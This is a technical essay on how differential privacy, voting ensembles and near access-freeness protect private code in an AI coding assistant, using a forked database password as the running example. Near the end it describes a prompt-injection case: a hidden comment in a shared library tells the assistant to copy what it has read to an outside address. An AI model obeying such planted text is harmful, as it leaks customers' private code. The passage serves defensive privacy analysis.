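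Urania does better than this because it divides its ε among several steps and lets only a few listed keywords through to the final model. These choices probably help at any ε, but the evidence for them comes from testing, as it does for Clio, and a cleverer attack could overturn it. At ε = 1, the company could rely on the proof without testing the system.

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, and Annamalai and colleagues assumed that each user had only one. For someone with 20 conversations in the data, the bound on ε is 20 times as large. Liu and colleagues leave a guarantee covering all of a user's conversations to future work.

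### From a private list to a private assistant

Suppose the company builds its list of permitted patterns with a noisy threshold at ε = 1, counts original authors, and uses the list as an output filter. Even unlimited queries to the filter then reveal nothing beyond the list, which is already differentially private. This prevents the attack in which researchers extracted secret keys one token at a time from a filter built directly on the training data. The company has to draw the noise once and store the result, because an attacker could average away fresh noise by repeating a query.

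But the guarantee covers only the list of permitted patterns. The model behind the filter was still trained on every customer's code, and it selects and orders the patterns in its output, so it can reveal a combination that only one firm uses.

The company could avoid this by training the model only on the released patterns, since any model built only from private output keeps the same guarantee. But a list of short, common phrases is far too little to learn programming from. To train on whole files and still have a guarantee, the company has to add the noise during training.

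## Training the whole model with differential privacy

The standard method for training a model with this kind of noise is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks. At each step of ordinary training, a program takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one. The gradient lists how much the model's error on that example would change if each parameter changed. The program averages the gradients and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error. A file containing the database password therefore pushes the parameters towards predicting the password. DP-SGD limits how much each example can move the parameters and adds noise to mask its effect.

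### One step of DP-SGD

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, considered training a model normally and adding noise to the finished parameters. They rejected this because nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can change the result of ordinary training. The noise would have to cover the worst case, which would ruin the model. Their method adds noise at every step instead:

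1. Pick each of the $N$ training examples independently with probability $q = L/N$, which gives a batch of about $L$ examples.
2. Calculate each example's gradient $g_i$ separately. If it is longer than a fixed limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$:

$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_i \rVert / C)}$$

3. Add up the shrunken gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every number in the total, and divide by $L$.
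4. Move the parameters $\theta$ against the result, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{L}\Bigl(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Bigr)$$

5. Record how much privacy the step used up, and repeat.

The second step, clipping, makes the proof possible. Suppose $C$ is 1 and the file with the password has a gradient of length 50, because the model gives random characters a very low probability. Clipping divides that gradient by 50. The file can now shift the total by at most 1, and the noise shifts it by a similar amount whether or not the file is included.

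One step reveals little, but training takes thousands of steps and the privacy losses add up. Random sampling reduces the total, since an observer can't know which steps used the file. Abadi and colleagues also found a tighter way to calculate the total. With batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, their method gives an ε of about 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gives 9.34 for the same training run.

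### Why the guarantee holds for every prompt

The assistant computes everything it writes from its parameters and the user's prompt. If the parameters satisfy differential privacy, so does any text anyone can get from them, including text from prompts no tester thought of. The guarantee also holds against an attacker who has the parameters, knows the training method and controls all the other training data, so planting copies doesn't get around it.

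Let $p$ be the probability that an attack produces the password from a model that trained without the file. If the file is in the data, the probability is at most

$$e^{\varepsilon} p + \delta$$

A random password of 16 printable characters has about 4 × 10³¹ possible values, so even an attacker with a billion guesses has almost no chance of finding it if the model wasn't trained on the file. With ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the limit is about one in nine billion. The company would need about 27 billion clean samples to get a limit that low, and they would cover only one prompt. But the calculation assumes that only one training example contains the password.

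The privacy guarantee also holds only if the program does what the proof describes. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found that many published proofs leave out the division at the end of the third step. Some programs divide by the actual batch size, or by an expected size calculated from the number of training examples, so adding one example changes the divisor and slightly changes the scale of the noise. A model with a billion parameters has a billion noise values at each step, so an attacker who knows the rest of the data can estimate that scale very precisely.

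They calculated that, in some settings, an attacker who detects half the examples that are present would wrongly flag fewer than 20% of those that are absent. The published guarantee implied that this error rate would be more than 40%. They also measured excess leakage in four implementations, three of which used Meta's Opacus library. Those tests covered single training steps on small datasets, where one example changes the divisor most, so they don't show that large models trained this way have leaked anything. The company can avoid the problem by choosing a divisor in advance that doesn't depend on the data.

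### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is the best test so far of whether DP-SGD can produce a useful language model from scratch. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier models trained with differential privacy had at most hundreds of millions of parameters, whereas VaultGemma has 1 billion. Google trained it on the 13-trillion-token mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles that it had used for Gemma 2 (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

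VaultGemma's developers ran the standard extraction test for memorization on about a million samples from the training data and found no exact matches and no near-matches within an edit distance of 10%. Every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some of its training text in this test. The test misses some memorized text, and the other models differed from VaultGemma in more than privacy, so private training may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is good, and it supports a privacy guarantee that was proved separately.

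The model is much weaker than ordinary models of its size. These are some of its benchmark scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 51.10 | 71.34 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 47.91 | 61.04 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.00 | 70.51 | 77.37 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 6.00 | 39.75 |

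Google says this is on par with non-private models from about five years earlier, which is roughly fair, though GPT-2 is clearly better on HellaSwag. The model also accepts only 1,024 tokens of input, according to Google's *vaultgemma-1b* model card, which is short for an assistant that has to read the code around the cursor.

Most of the added computation comes from the large batches. DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to the summed gradients whatever the batch size, so doubling the batch halves the noise in the average. VaultGemma was trained on 2,048 of Google's own chips, with about 518,000 sequences, or 530 million tokens, in each of its 100,000 updates, which works out to about four passes through the whole training mixture. In Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha and McKenna advised developers to train a much smaller model, with much larger batches, than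 they would without privacy. They also found that accepting a higher ε brings diminishing returns unless the developer adds computing power or data.

Clipping every gradient separately also used to be slow, but *Private Training Large-Scale Models with Efficient DP-SGD* (Wang, 2025) reported 90% of normal training speed in a test with the 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The test measured speed, and a developer would still need the huge batches to get a good model.

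The noise also harms larger models more. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) showed in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* that the noise in a layer grows with the square root of the layer's width, while the clipped signal stays about the same size. A layer four times as wide therefore has about twice as much noise relative to its signal. They worked out how to choose training settings on a small private model and transfer them to a larger one, which could save a lot of computation, but they tested language models only up to GPT-2. As of late 2026, VaultGemma still appears to be the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy.

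### Seven copies and forty-one copies

Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. Because the privacy unit is the sequence, protection again depends on how many sequences contain the fact.

A sequence doesn't correspond to a document or a person. Google's program cuts long documents into several sequences and packs short ones together, so a password that appears at the top and bottom of a long file may be in two sequences. The developers also sampled good sources more heavily and could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Sinha and colleagues point out that the guarantee treats each repeat as a separate unit.

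A general bound shows what is left of the guarantee for $k$ copies. Remove them one at a time and apply the definition at each step. Each removal contributes another factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, and the δ terms accumulate:

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_{-k}) \in S] + k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta$$

Here $D_{-k}$ is the data without any of the copies. For seven copies of a VaultGemma sequence, ε becomes 14 and δ becomes about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. (Adding the δ terms exactly, without rounding each up to the largest, gives 2 × 10⁻⁵.)

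The factor $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million. Suppose the document contains a four-digit alarm code, which an attacker could guess with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the document appears once, training on it can raise that probability to at most 0.07%. With seven copies the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't rule out an attack that always works. The bound is tighter for a long random password, because an attacker has almost no chance of guessing it and the limit depends almost entirely on δ. With seven copies, that limit is about 1 in 8,000, more than a million times weaker than for a single copy. If a million such passwords each appeared seven times, the bound would allow about 125 leaks.

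The database password has 41 copies. If each is in a separate sequence, ε is 82 and the δ term is about 10²⁶. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, as it already is at 13 copies.

The bound doesn't mean VaultGemma would print the password. It applies to any differentially private procedure, however poorly it protects groups of records, and an analysis of DP-SGD itself would give a lower figure. At VaultGemma's settings, training would use each copy about four times, and two copies would rarely fall into the same batch. But the company can't quote a better number until somebody calculates it, and quoting "ε = 2" would seriously mislead the customer whose password was forked.

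If the company deduplicated the data before training and removed 40 of the copies, the remaining copy would have almost the original protection, though each missed copy would add another 2 to ε. The company would also have to account for the deduplication itself, because one file's presence can decide whether another stays in the data, as in the attack by Debenedetti and colleagues. It could instead treat a repository and all its forks as one unit and clip their combined gradient. Either way, it would have to trace the copies, as it did for the threshold.

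### Data about one person in other people's records

Copies are an extreme case of correlated data, in which one record reveals something about another. In 2011, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala published a "no free lunch" theorem about such data, proving that no method can both release useful information and protect individuals under every possible assumption about how the data was generated. The theorem also applies to differential privacy, which people had often described as needing no assumptions about the data.

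A disease might be so contagious that either all ten people in a household have it or none do. If a health agency publishes the number of cases with enough Laplace noise for ε = 1 per person, the noise will typically change the true number, which is 0 or 10, by about 1. Anyone who guesses that all ten are ill when the published number is above 5, and that none are otherwise, will be right about any particular member 99.7% of the time.

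Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal treat this kind of inference as a weakness in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* and propose "dependent differential privacy", which takes the links between records into account. Defenders of the original definition, including Frank McSherry, one of its inventors, reply that it limits what Bob's own data adds to such inferences and was never meant to prevent them. If Bob had refused to take part, the true number would have been 0 or 9, and the same guess would have been right 99.4% of the time. His record made almost no difference, so he has little reason to withhold it.

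I̶n the household, the reply is convincing.

The other nine people's illness is information about them too, and nobody could study contagious diseases if one person's refusal meant erasing it. The reply fails for the password, which is in the other 40 repositories only because people copied the developer's file. The privacy unit therefore has to be everything that derives from one author, as with the noisy threshold.

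### Making each user the privacy unit

Sinha and McKenna say that protecting users would be better than protecting sequences wherever a developer knows which data belongs to whom. Google protects users this way when it trains the models that suggest the next word on Gboard. Each phone calculates an update from its own user's typing, and Google's system clips that update, combines it with thousands of others and adds noise. Clipping limits how much a person's updates can affect the model, even if that person types the same phrase 500 times.

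*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reported that more than 30 on-device language models trained with differential privacy were in use, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. In user tests, the models did about as well as earlier ones without differential privacy, or significantly better than the non-neural models they replaced. Xu and Zhang call ε = 1 a strong guarantee and ε = 10 a reasonable one, but $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, so experience with attacks justifies the second label more than the proof does.

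The strongest guarantees needed a very large population. For Portuguese in Brazil, more than 12,000 phones took part in each of 2,000 training rounds, and no phone could take part more than twice. Spain has fewer users, and its model reached only ε = 3.42 even with the improved algorithm.

If a company whose code assistant has 300 customers made each customer one unit and included all of them in every batch, the noise in the average would be 40 times as large as with 12,000 phones, for the same σ and $C$. The company would also lose the benefit of sampling, since no customer would ever be left out of a step. Making each programmer a unit is more realistic, since 300 firms may employ tens of thousands of them. This would protect the forked password if the company traced the copies, but it would not protect a secret that many employees typed.

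### Private fine-tuning on a public base

A company can avoid much of the drawbacks of DP-SGD by starting with a model that somebody else has trained on public data and using DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on private data. The model can already write code, so the noisy training only has to adapt it. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete* takes this approach with a code completion model, partly so that suggestions can suit a particular user or project.

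In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented a similar workflow for businesses that uses the software library behind VaultGemma. The workflow was meant to protect one specific set of fine-tuning data from extraction.

Fine-tuning still needs plenty of private data. In *PE-SGD*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that DP-SGD performs much worse when private data is scarce, because the same amount of noise is spread over fewer examples.

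In 2024, Florian Tramèr and colleagues objected to calling such models private. Their main argument was that "public" web data includes text that people never meant to share widely, or that somebody else posted about them. The base model may have memorized this text, and private fine-tuning doesn't remove it. They also argued that researchers overestimate how well the method works, because their test tasks often resemble the public data. Their third objection was that the best base models are too large for users to run themselves, so users have to send their private text to a company's servers. Sinha and colleagues cite this work as a reason to train VaultGemma privately from the beginning.

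The objection is right about the label, but it has less force against a narrow promise to the company's own customers. If the base model never saw their repositories, a guarantee like the one sought in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) covers the data those customers handed over. If the password was ever in a public repository, however, the base model may already have memorized it, and the guarantee for fine-tuning does not cover that copy.

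### Privacy and false statements

Limiting what a model learns from each example also limits what it learns about rare facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues tested whether private training makes models state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 231 articles on science and 124 on AI that didn't exist when GPT-J's original training data was collected. The privacy guarantee applied to individual 512-token sequences.

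The researchers then gave the model an article's title and had it write the article. A second model split the result into individual claims and checked them against the real article. The table shows the average share of claims that the second model judged correct.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
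| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by four or five percentage points, and private fine-tuning lost most or all of that gain. Five graduate students checked claims from 30 of the AI articles. In the half with better automatic scores, they rated 51% of the ordinary model's claims as correct, compared with 43% of the private model's at ε = 16. The source article supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

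Ramesh and colleagues conclude that private training increases hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. They suggest this is partly because the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones, and they did find this wider spread in the privately trained models. But judging by GPT-J's scores before fine-tuning, a simpler explanation for most of the difference may be that the private models learned little from the new articles and still had to write a full article for the test. At ε = 8, the model scored only slightly below the original GPT-J on AI and slightly above it on science. Private fine-tuning also had no significant effect on facts the model had already learned.

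The results for VaultGemma are worse. On the science articles, 39.5% of its claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, even though it came out before those articles were written and VaultGemma had probably trained on them. On the AI articles, VaultGemma reached 43.2%, well above GPT-2's 27.7% but below Gemma 3's 51.9%.

In another experiment, the researchers invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and repeated each one between 1 and 60 times per pass through the data. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned even facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only facts that appeared 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times in total.

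On this evidence, a model with a low ε might well fail to learn the password from 41 forks, although the group bound doesn't guarantee this. But the dataset was tiny, so the noise was large compared with what the facts could contribute. VaultGemma learned many facts at ε = 2 because it had trillions of tokens and enormous batches. The company would have to plant forked canaries in its own data to find out whether its model would learn such a secret. It should also plant some harmless rare facts, such as the name of a function in a library that only one customer uses, because noise strong enough to hide the password will probably keep the assistant from learning that function too.

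## Letting separately trained models vote on each output

A company can also train models without noise and protect the data each time it produces an output. It splits the data into parts that don't overlap, trains one model on each part, and outputs a token only if enough of the models choose it. This fits the idea behind a frequency threshold better than counting strings does, because it requires agreement among models that learned from different sources.

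### PATE's noisy vote

The best-known version is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which Papernot, Abadi and colleagues developed for classifying images and medical records in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016). If all of one person's data is in a single part of the training data, removing it can change only one model's vote. But one vote can still decide a close result, so PATE adds random noise to each vote count before picking the winner, much as a noisy threshold does.

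Every answer weakens the privacy guarantee. In one experiment, the models read house numbers in photographs, and the standard calculation gave an ε of about 26 for 1,000 answers. A closer analysis lowered this to 8.19, because one changed vote rarely changes the answer when nearly all the models agree. The lower figure depends on how the models voted, so publishing it reveals a little about the private data.

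If users could question the models directly, ε would grow with each question. Papernot and colleagues instead had the models label a fixed number of public examples, then trained a new "student" model on those labels. The student's privacy guarantee, like DP-SGD's, holds for any number of questions, even against an attacker who has its parameters. The original models have no such guarantee, so they must stay secret.

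*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) added a threshold, and the system gives no answer if the highest count plus some noise falls below it. The researchers generally looked for thresholds of 60% to 80% of the number of models, since a vote without a clear winner reveals more about the training data and is more often wrong. On the house numbers, this gave 3,098 answers at an ε of 4.96, and the student was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 92.8% for a model trained without privacy. On a harder task with 150 printed symbols and 5,000 voting models, the student was right 75.5% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the model trained without privacy.

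### One model with the password, then thirty

Suppose the company trains 100 models, adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the vote count, and requires the result to be at least 60. An attacker types the line that comes before the database password. For simplicity, this example treats the password as a single token and leaves out the second round of noise that PATE uses to pick the winner.

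| Models that choose the password | Other models | Most votes wins | 60 votes required, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 agree on a harmless line | Harmless line | Harmless line, 84% of the time |
| 1 | At most 5 agree on anything | Some other guess | Almost never an answer |
| 30 | 70 agree on a harmless line | Harmless line | Harmless line, 84% of the time |
| 30 | At most 5 agree on anything | Password | No answer, except about once in 740 tries |

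Thirty is realistic, since the 41 repositories would land in about 34 of the 100 parts if the company assigned them at random. The last row is also realistic, because nothing would lead models that weren't trained on a random password to agree on how it continues, especially once the attacker has typed its first few characters.

A simple plurality vote therefore releases the forked password. A rule that reused N = 10 by requiring ten models to agree would also release it. The 60-vote rule blocks the password at 41 copies, but with 120 copies it would appear in about 70 parts and pass 84% of the time.

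The company can prevent this by splitting the data by source, with the original repository and all its forks in one part. Only one model can then learn the password, however many forks there are. Putting each customer's data in a single part also protects the credit card number that a hundred employees typed. A few mistakes in tracing copies have little effect on the vote, since three stray forks would add at most three votes. They weaken the formal guarantee more, because ε is four times as large for a secret that appears in four parts of the data.

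### From labels to text

PATE gives one answer per image, but a 30-token code completion needs 30 answers, each chosen from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens. So many options make the noise a serious problem. With 250 models and noise with a standard deviation of 40, as in the house-number experiment, the largest boost that noise gives any of the 50,000 tokens would typically be about 170 votes.

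In *Submix*, Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) found that, at their chosen privacy level, PATE's noisy vote was no better than a public model at predicting even one token. Their method, SubMix, uses the randomness already present when a language model samples its next token. It splits each part of the training data in two and fine-tunes a model on each half. SubMix gives the two models more weight when their predictions are similar and relies more on the public model when they differ, because one of them may then have memorized something.

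That comparison fails if both halves contain a fork. SubMix typically used eight parts, with a model trained on each half, for 16 models in total. If 41 forks were assigned at random, about 15 of those models would train on at least one. They would predict the same password, and removing any one part would barely change the output, so SubMix would record almost no loss of privacy while revealing the password.

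Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, compared each private model with the public one instead. Their method, PMixED, mixes the prediction $p_i$ of each private model with the public prediction $p_0$:

$$\bar p_i = \lambda_i\, p_i + (1-\lambda_i)\, p_0$$

The method mixes each private model's prediction with the public model's prediction, $p_0$. It makes the private model's weight, $\lambda_i$, as large as possible while keeping the mixture within a fixed distance of $p_0$, then averages the mixtures and samples a token. If a private model predicts the password with near certainty and the public model wasn't trained on it, $\lambda_i$ has to be close to zero. Because the limit applies to each model separately, even thirty models trained on the password can't move the average beyond it. The leaks from successive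 tokens still add up, and if the password is in 30 parts of the training data, the general bound for groups multiplies ε by 30, from 8 to 240.

Both teams fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each token, so lower is better.

| Method | Tokens answered | Stated ε | Public model | Private method | Ordinary fine-tuning |
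|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubMix | 1,024 | 2 | 37.5 | 26.9 | 20.0 |
| PMixED | 1,024 | 8 | 38.63 | 31.95 | 25.11 |

The two ε values aren't comparable because SubMix's is on another scale. Ginart and colleagues' conversion formula turns it into about 13.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. SubMix's guarantee is also weaker than differential privacy, since it covers only the removal of a part from the dataset actually used. PMixED satisfies the full definition for whole parts. Its perplexity was about 1 point lower than DP-SGD's at the same ε, even though DP-SGD's guarantee covered only single text samples.

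But 1,024 tokens is the total for all users, enough for about 34 completions of 30 tokens. After that, the company must use the public model or accept a weaker guarantee. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, raised the total to almost 100,000 tokens at an ε of about 5.25, partly by using the public model alone whenever the private models differed too much from it. That would still give each of 300 customers only about 11 completions. The company also can't know this ε until it has generated the tokens, and publishing it leaks information, as with PATE.

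The computation is more manageable. SubMix needed about eight times as much computation and storage as a single model. PMixED trained 80 models, but each was a small set of extra parameters for the same base model, and on average only 2.4 took part in each prediction. Like private fine-tuning, these methods don't protect a secret that the public model has already memorized.

### Generating private text once

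The company can avoid a limit on users' questions as PATE does, by using up the whole privacy budget before release. In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) used a single existing model to generate artificial training examples, without training it on the private data. They gave it a batch of about 250 prompts, each containing one private text and a request for something similar. They then limited the model's next-token scores for each prompt, averaged the scores across the batch and sampled one token. They added that token to every prompt and repeated the process.

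Their simpler formula shows how many tokens a batch can provide. With $s$ prompts, scores limited to between $-c$ and $c$, and a sampling temperature $\tau$ (higher means more random), $r$ tokens give

$$\rho = \frac{r}{2}\left(\frac{c}{s\tau}\right)^2, \qquad \varepsilon = \rho + \sqrt{4\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

With $s$ = 250, $c$ = 10, $\tau$ = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, an ε of 1 allows about 87 tokens per batch, so 250 private texts yield a short paragraph. Each text is in only one batch, so the company can process thousands of batches without the ε values adding up.

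Amin and colleagues also ran a prompt with no private text in it. When its prediction was close enough to the private average, they took the next token from that prediction, and the token didn't count towards $r$. (The formula above leaves out the privacy loss from the comparison itself.) This works especially well for predictable structure such as brackets and field names. In structured data, as few as 20% of the tokens had to come from the private prompts, and code should benefit in the same way.

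They generated between 2,500 and 200,000 examples per dataset at ε values from 1 to 10. Earlier methods of this kind had produced fewer than ten examples. Classifiers trained on these larger sets were reasonably accurate, but less accurate than those trained on text from the best privately fine-tuned models.

Amin and colleagues suggest assigning prompts to batches by a hash of their text, which would put 41 identical files in the same batch and make them about a sixth of its prompts. That doesn't help, because the guarantee here covers one prompt. The company would have to remove the copies first.

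### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak had copyright in mind when they proposed a different rule for combining models. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), they compare a model $p$ with a "safe" model that trained without access to a protected work $C$. The model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt $x$ and every output $y$ it can produce,

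$$\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\text{safe}_C(y \mid x)} \le k$$

The probability of producing something similar to $C$ is then at most $2^k$ times the probability for a model that never saw $C$.

To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the data in two, train models $q_1$ and $q_2$, and give each output the lower of its two probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y \mid x),\, q_2(y \mid x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

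Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In effect, either model can block an output by giving it a very low probability. Suppose only the first half of the data contains the password, and $q_1$ gives it a probability of 0.5. The other model gives it the probability of a blind guess, about one in 4 × 10³¹. If the two models otherwise agree, $Z$ is 0.5, $k$ is 1 bit, and the combined model is at most twice as likely as a blind guess to print the password.

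If each half contains a fork, both models give the password a probability of 0.5, and so does the combined model. The calculated $k$ is 0, the best possible value, because $q_1$ and $q_2$ agree. But the assistant still prints the password half the time, because neither model was safe for this password. If the company splits the forks at random, the chance that all 41 repositories land in the same half is about one in a trillion.

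Vyas and colleagues state that their basic method assumes each work occurs in only one training example. For a work that occurs in $m$ examples, they split the training data into $m + 1$ parts, so that at least one model is trained without the work and can veto it. The password would need 42 parts. Long quotations also count, so a novel quoted in hundreds of reviews would need hundreds of parts unless the company put all the reviews in the same part as the novel. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping texts by content or author, but expect the grouping to be approximate in practice.

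In tests, the method did little harm to quality. Combining two language models with 350 million parameters even lowered prediction error slightly, from 3.2 to 3.16. In an image experiment, the researchers added many copies of two pictures to the training data, with each picture in a different half, and used a variant of the method with $k$ of about 501 bits. None of 2,000 generated images matched either picture.

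A limit of 501 bits may offer some protection for an image, which Vyas and colleagues estimate takes about 7,700 bits to specify. A random 16-character password takes only 105 bits, so the same limit would allow a model to print it every time. Vyas and colleagues say their method doesn't address privacy. A few leaked bits are unlikely to infringe copyright but could reveal a diagnosis.

### How a near access-free model can still copy

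Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that the definition doesn't rule out word-for-word copying. In his first construction, the training program also stores a table that links a description of each work's ideas to its full text. When a user enters the description, the model trained on the work outputs it with certainty, while the other model gives it only a tiny probability. Every other output has zero probability under the first model, so only the work has a nonzero probability after taking the minimum. Dividing by $Z$ then raises that probability to 1.

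This example doesn't contradict the original theorem, because $k$ can vary with the prompt and is huge for this one. The example also requires $q_1$ to put all its probability on the password. If $q_1$ left even a one-in-a-billion chance for other text that is also plausible under $q_2$, taking the minimum would suppress the password almost completely. Cohen accepts that the method may work well in many ordinary settings, but he objects to calling it provable protection.

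His second proof is more worrying for a code assistant, because it holds even if $k$ is tiny for every prompt. The limit applies to one answer at a time, and a user can ask many questions. For example, a model could answer "heads" or "tails" almost at random, but slightly favour one side depending on one bit of the training data. With $k$ = 0.1, the favoured side can come up 53.6% of the time, and a few thousand repetitions would show which side it is. Cohen proved that a user can reconstruct an entire dataset from a model like this, and that the number of questions needed grows only polynomially with the size of the data.

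Legal scholars have raised other objections. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann pointed out that you can't excuse copying a work by saying you would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Elkin-Koren and colleagues argued that copyright can't be reduced to privacy, because privacy-based rules are too strict about ideas, fair use and works in the public domain, and too lenient when many training texts contain the same protected passage. Cohen agrees with both points but replies that nobody proposed replacing copyright law with a formula. He argues that a rule that is too strict can still be enough to prevent infringement, whereas one that is too lenient can't. He therefore treats repeated passages as the problem that any guarantee has to solve.

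His alternative is named after the clean room, a procedure in which engineers build a compatible product without seeing the original. It compares the real model with one trained without a particular work or anything derived from it. If a user's chance of copying the work would be at most β with the second model, the guarantee limits the same user's chance of copying it with the real model to κ. The guarantee covers everything the user does, including asking many questions.

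Cohen proved that training with differential privacy achieves this if no copyrighted work is the source of more than one item in the training data. With $n$ copyrighted works in the data, the guarantee holds for

$$\kappa \ge (e^{\varepsilon} n + 1)\,\beta + n\,\delta$$

With ε = 5, 200,000 works and a negligible δ, a user who accepts a 10% risk needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Cohen's example gives 10⁻⁶, apparently because it leaves out the factor $e^5$. He guesses that a careful user could achieve a β between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, but nobody, including the user, can check this. He thinks it would be feasible to clean tens of thousands of items this thoroughly for fine-tuning, but hopeless to do so for a dataset large enough to train a general model from scratch.

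Cohen also proposes that when copying happens anyway, the company that provides the model should pay if the copied work appeared too often in its training data. Experts could check this by examining the data. The same high count that lets text through the company's frequency threshold would therefore make the company liable.

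## Choosing a protection and wording the claim

So far, every guarantee for the forked password has depended on tracing its copies. The company can avoid most of that tracing by keeping private code out of its models or by making the password useless to anyone who finds it.

### Measures that need no statistics

The simplest measure is to leave customers' private repositories out of the training data. A model can't memorize text it never trained on, however many queries an attacker makes. The measure fails if the same text enters the training data another way. One of the 40 forks might be public, or the base model's developer might have collected a copy years ago. Deleting single strings would leave near-copies behind, so the company should exclude whole repositories along with their forks. The drawback is that the assistant will know nothing about the libraries only the company's customers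 use.

A credential scanner searches code for passwords, keys and access tokens. Like a redaction filter, it will miss some random passwords. When it finds a credential, the owner has to revoke it, which for a password means changing it on the database. Deleting the file isn't enough, because Git keeps old versions and each fork has its own copy. Revocation stops every copy from working at once, including copies that nobody has found and any copy in a model's parameters, which neither noise nor counting can do. But it only helps with secrets that can change, which rules out a home address or a diagnosis. An old password can also still help an attacker if its owner used it elsewhere, or merely replaced "Harbour2025" with "Harbour2026".

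The company could also train one model per customer, usually a shared base model plus a small set of extra parameters fitted to that customer's code. One customer's model then can't reveal text found only in another customer's code, unless the company loads the wrong parameters. Separate models don't protect data within a firm. A trainee's assistant might output salaries from a repository the trainee can't open, and the smaller dataset makes such text easier to memorize. In the running example, two contractors also have forks, so the password could end up in three models.

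To protect files inside a firm as well, the company can keep private code in a searchable store and leave it out of training. When a programmer asks a question, a program searches only the files that programmer may open and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the program checks permissions before the model receives anything, no prompt can extract a forbidden file. A customer can also delete a file without waiting for a new model. The protection depends on the permissions, so a firm that lets every employee open every repository gains little from it.

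A store also creates new ways to leak. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) lists as one type of incident AI agents that send out database contents through compromised retrieval systems. For example, a comment hidden in a shared library might instruct the assistant to copy whatever it has read to an outside address. The permission check wouldn't stop this, because the programmer was allowed to open both files. Mireshghallah, in *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, reported that leakage rose from 0% to 20% over 50 queries when models had access to persistent data stores. She attributes such leaks to models' poor grasp of context, so a company shouldn't let the model decide who may see what. The company also shouldn't train later models on logs of these prompts, because that would put the private code back into the training data.

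### When European regulators accept the word "anonymous"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information, so companies have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, addressed such claims in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion concludes that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators have to judge each case. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of getting that data through queries even by accident, must be "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used. Regulators have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

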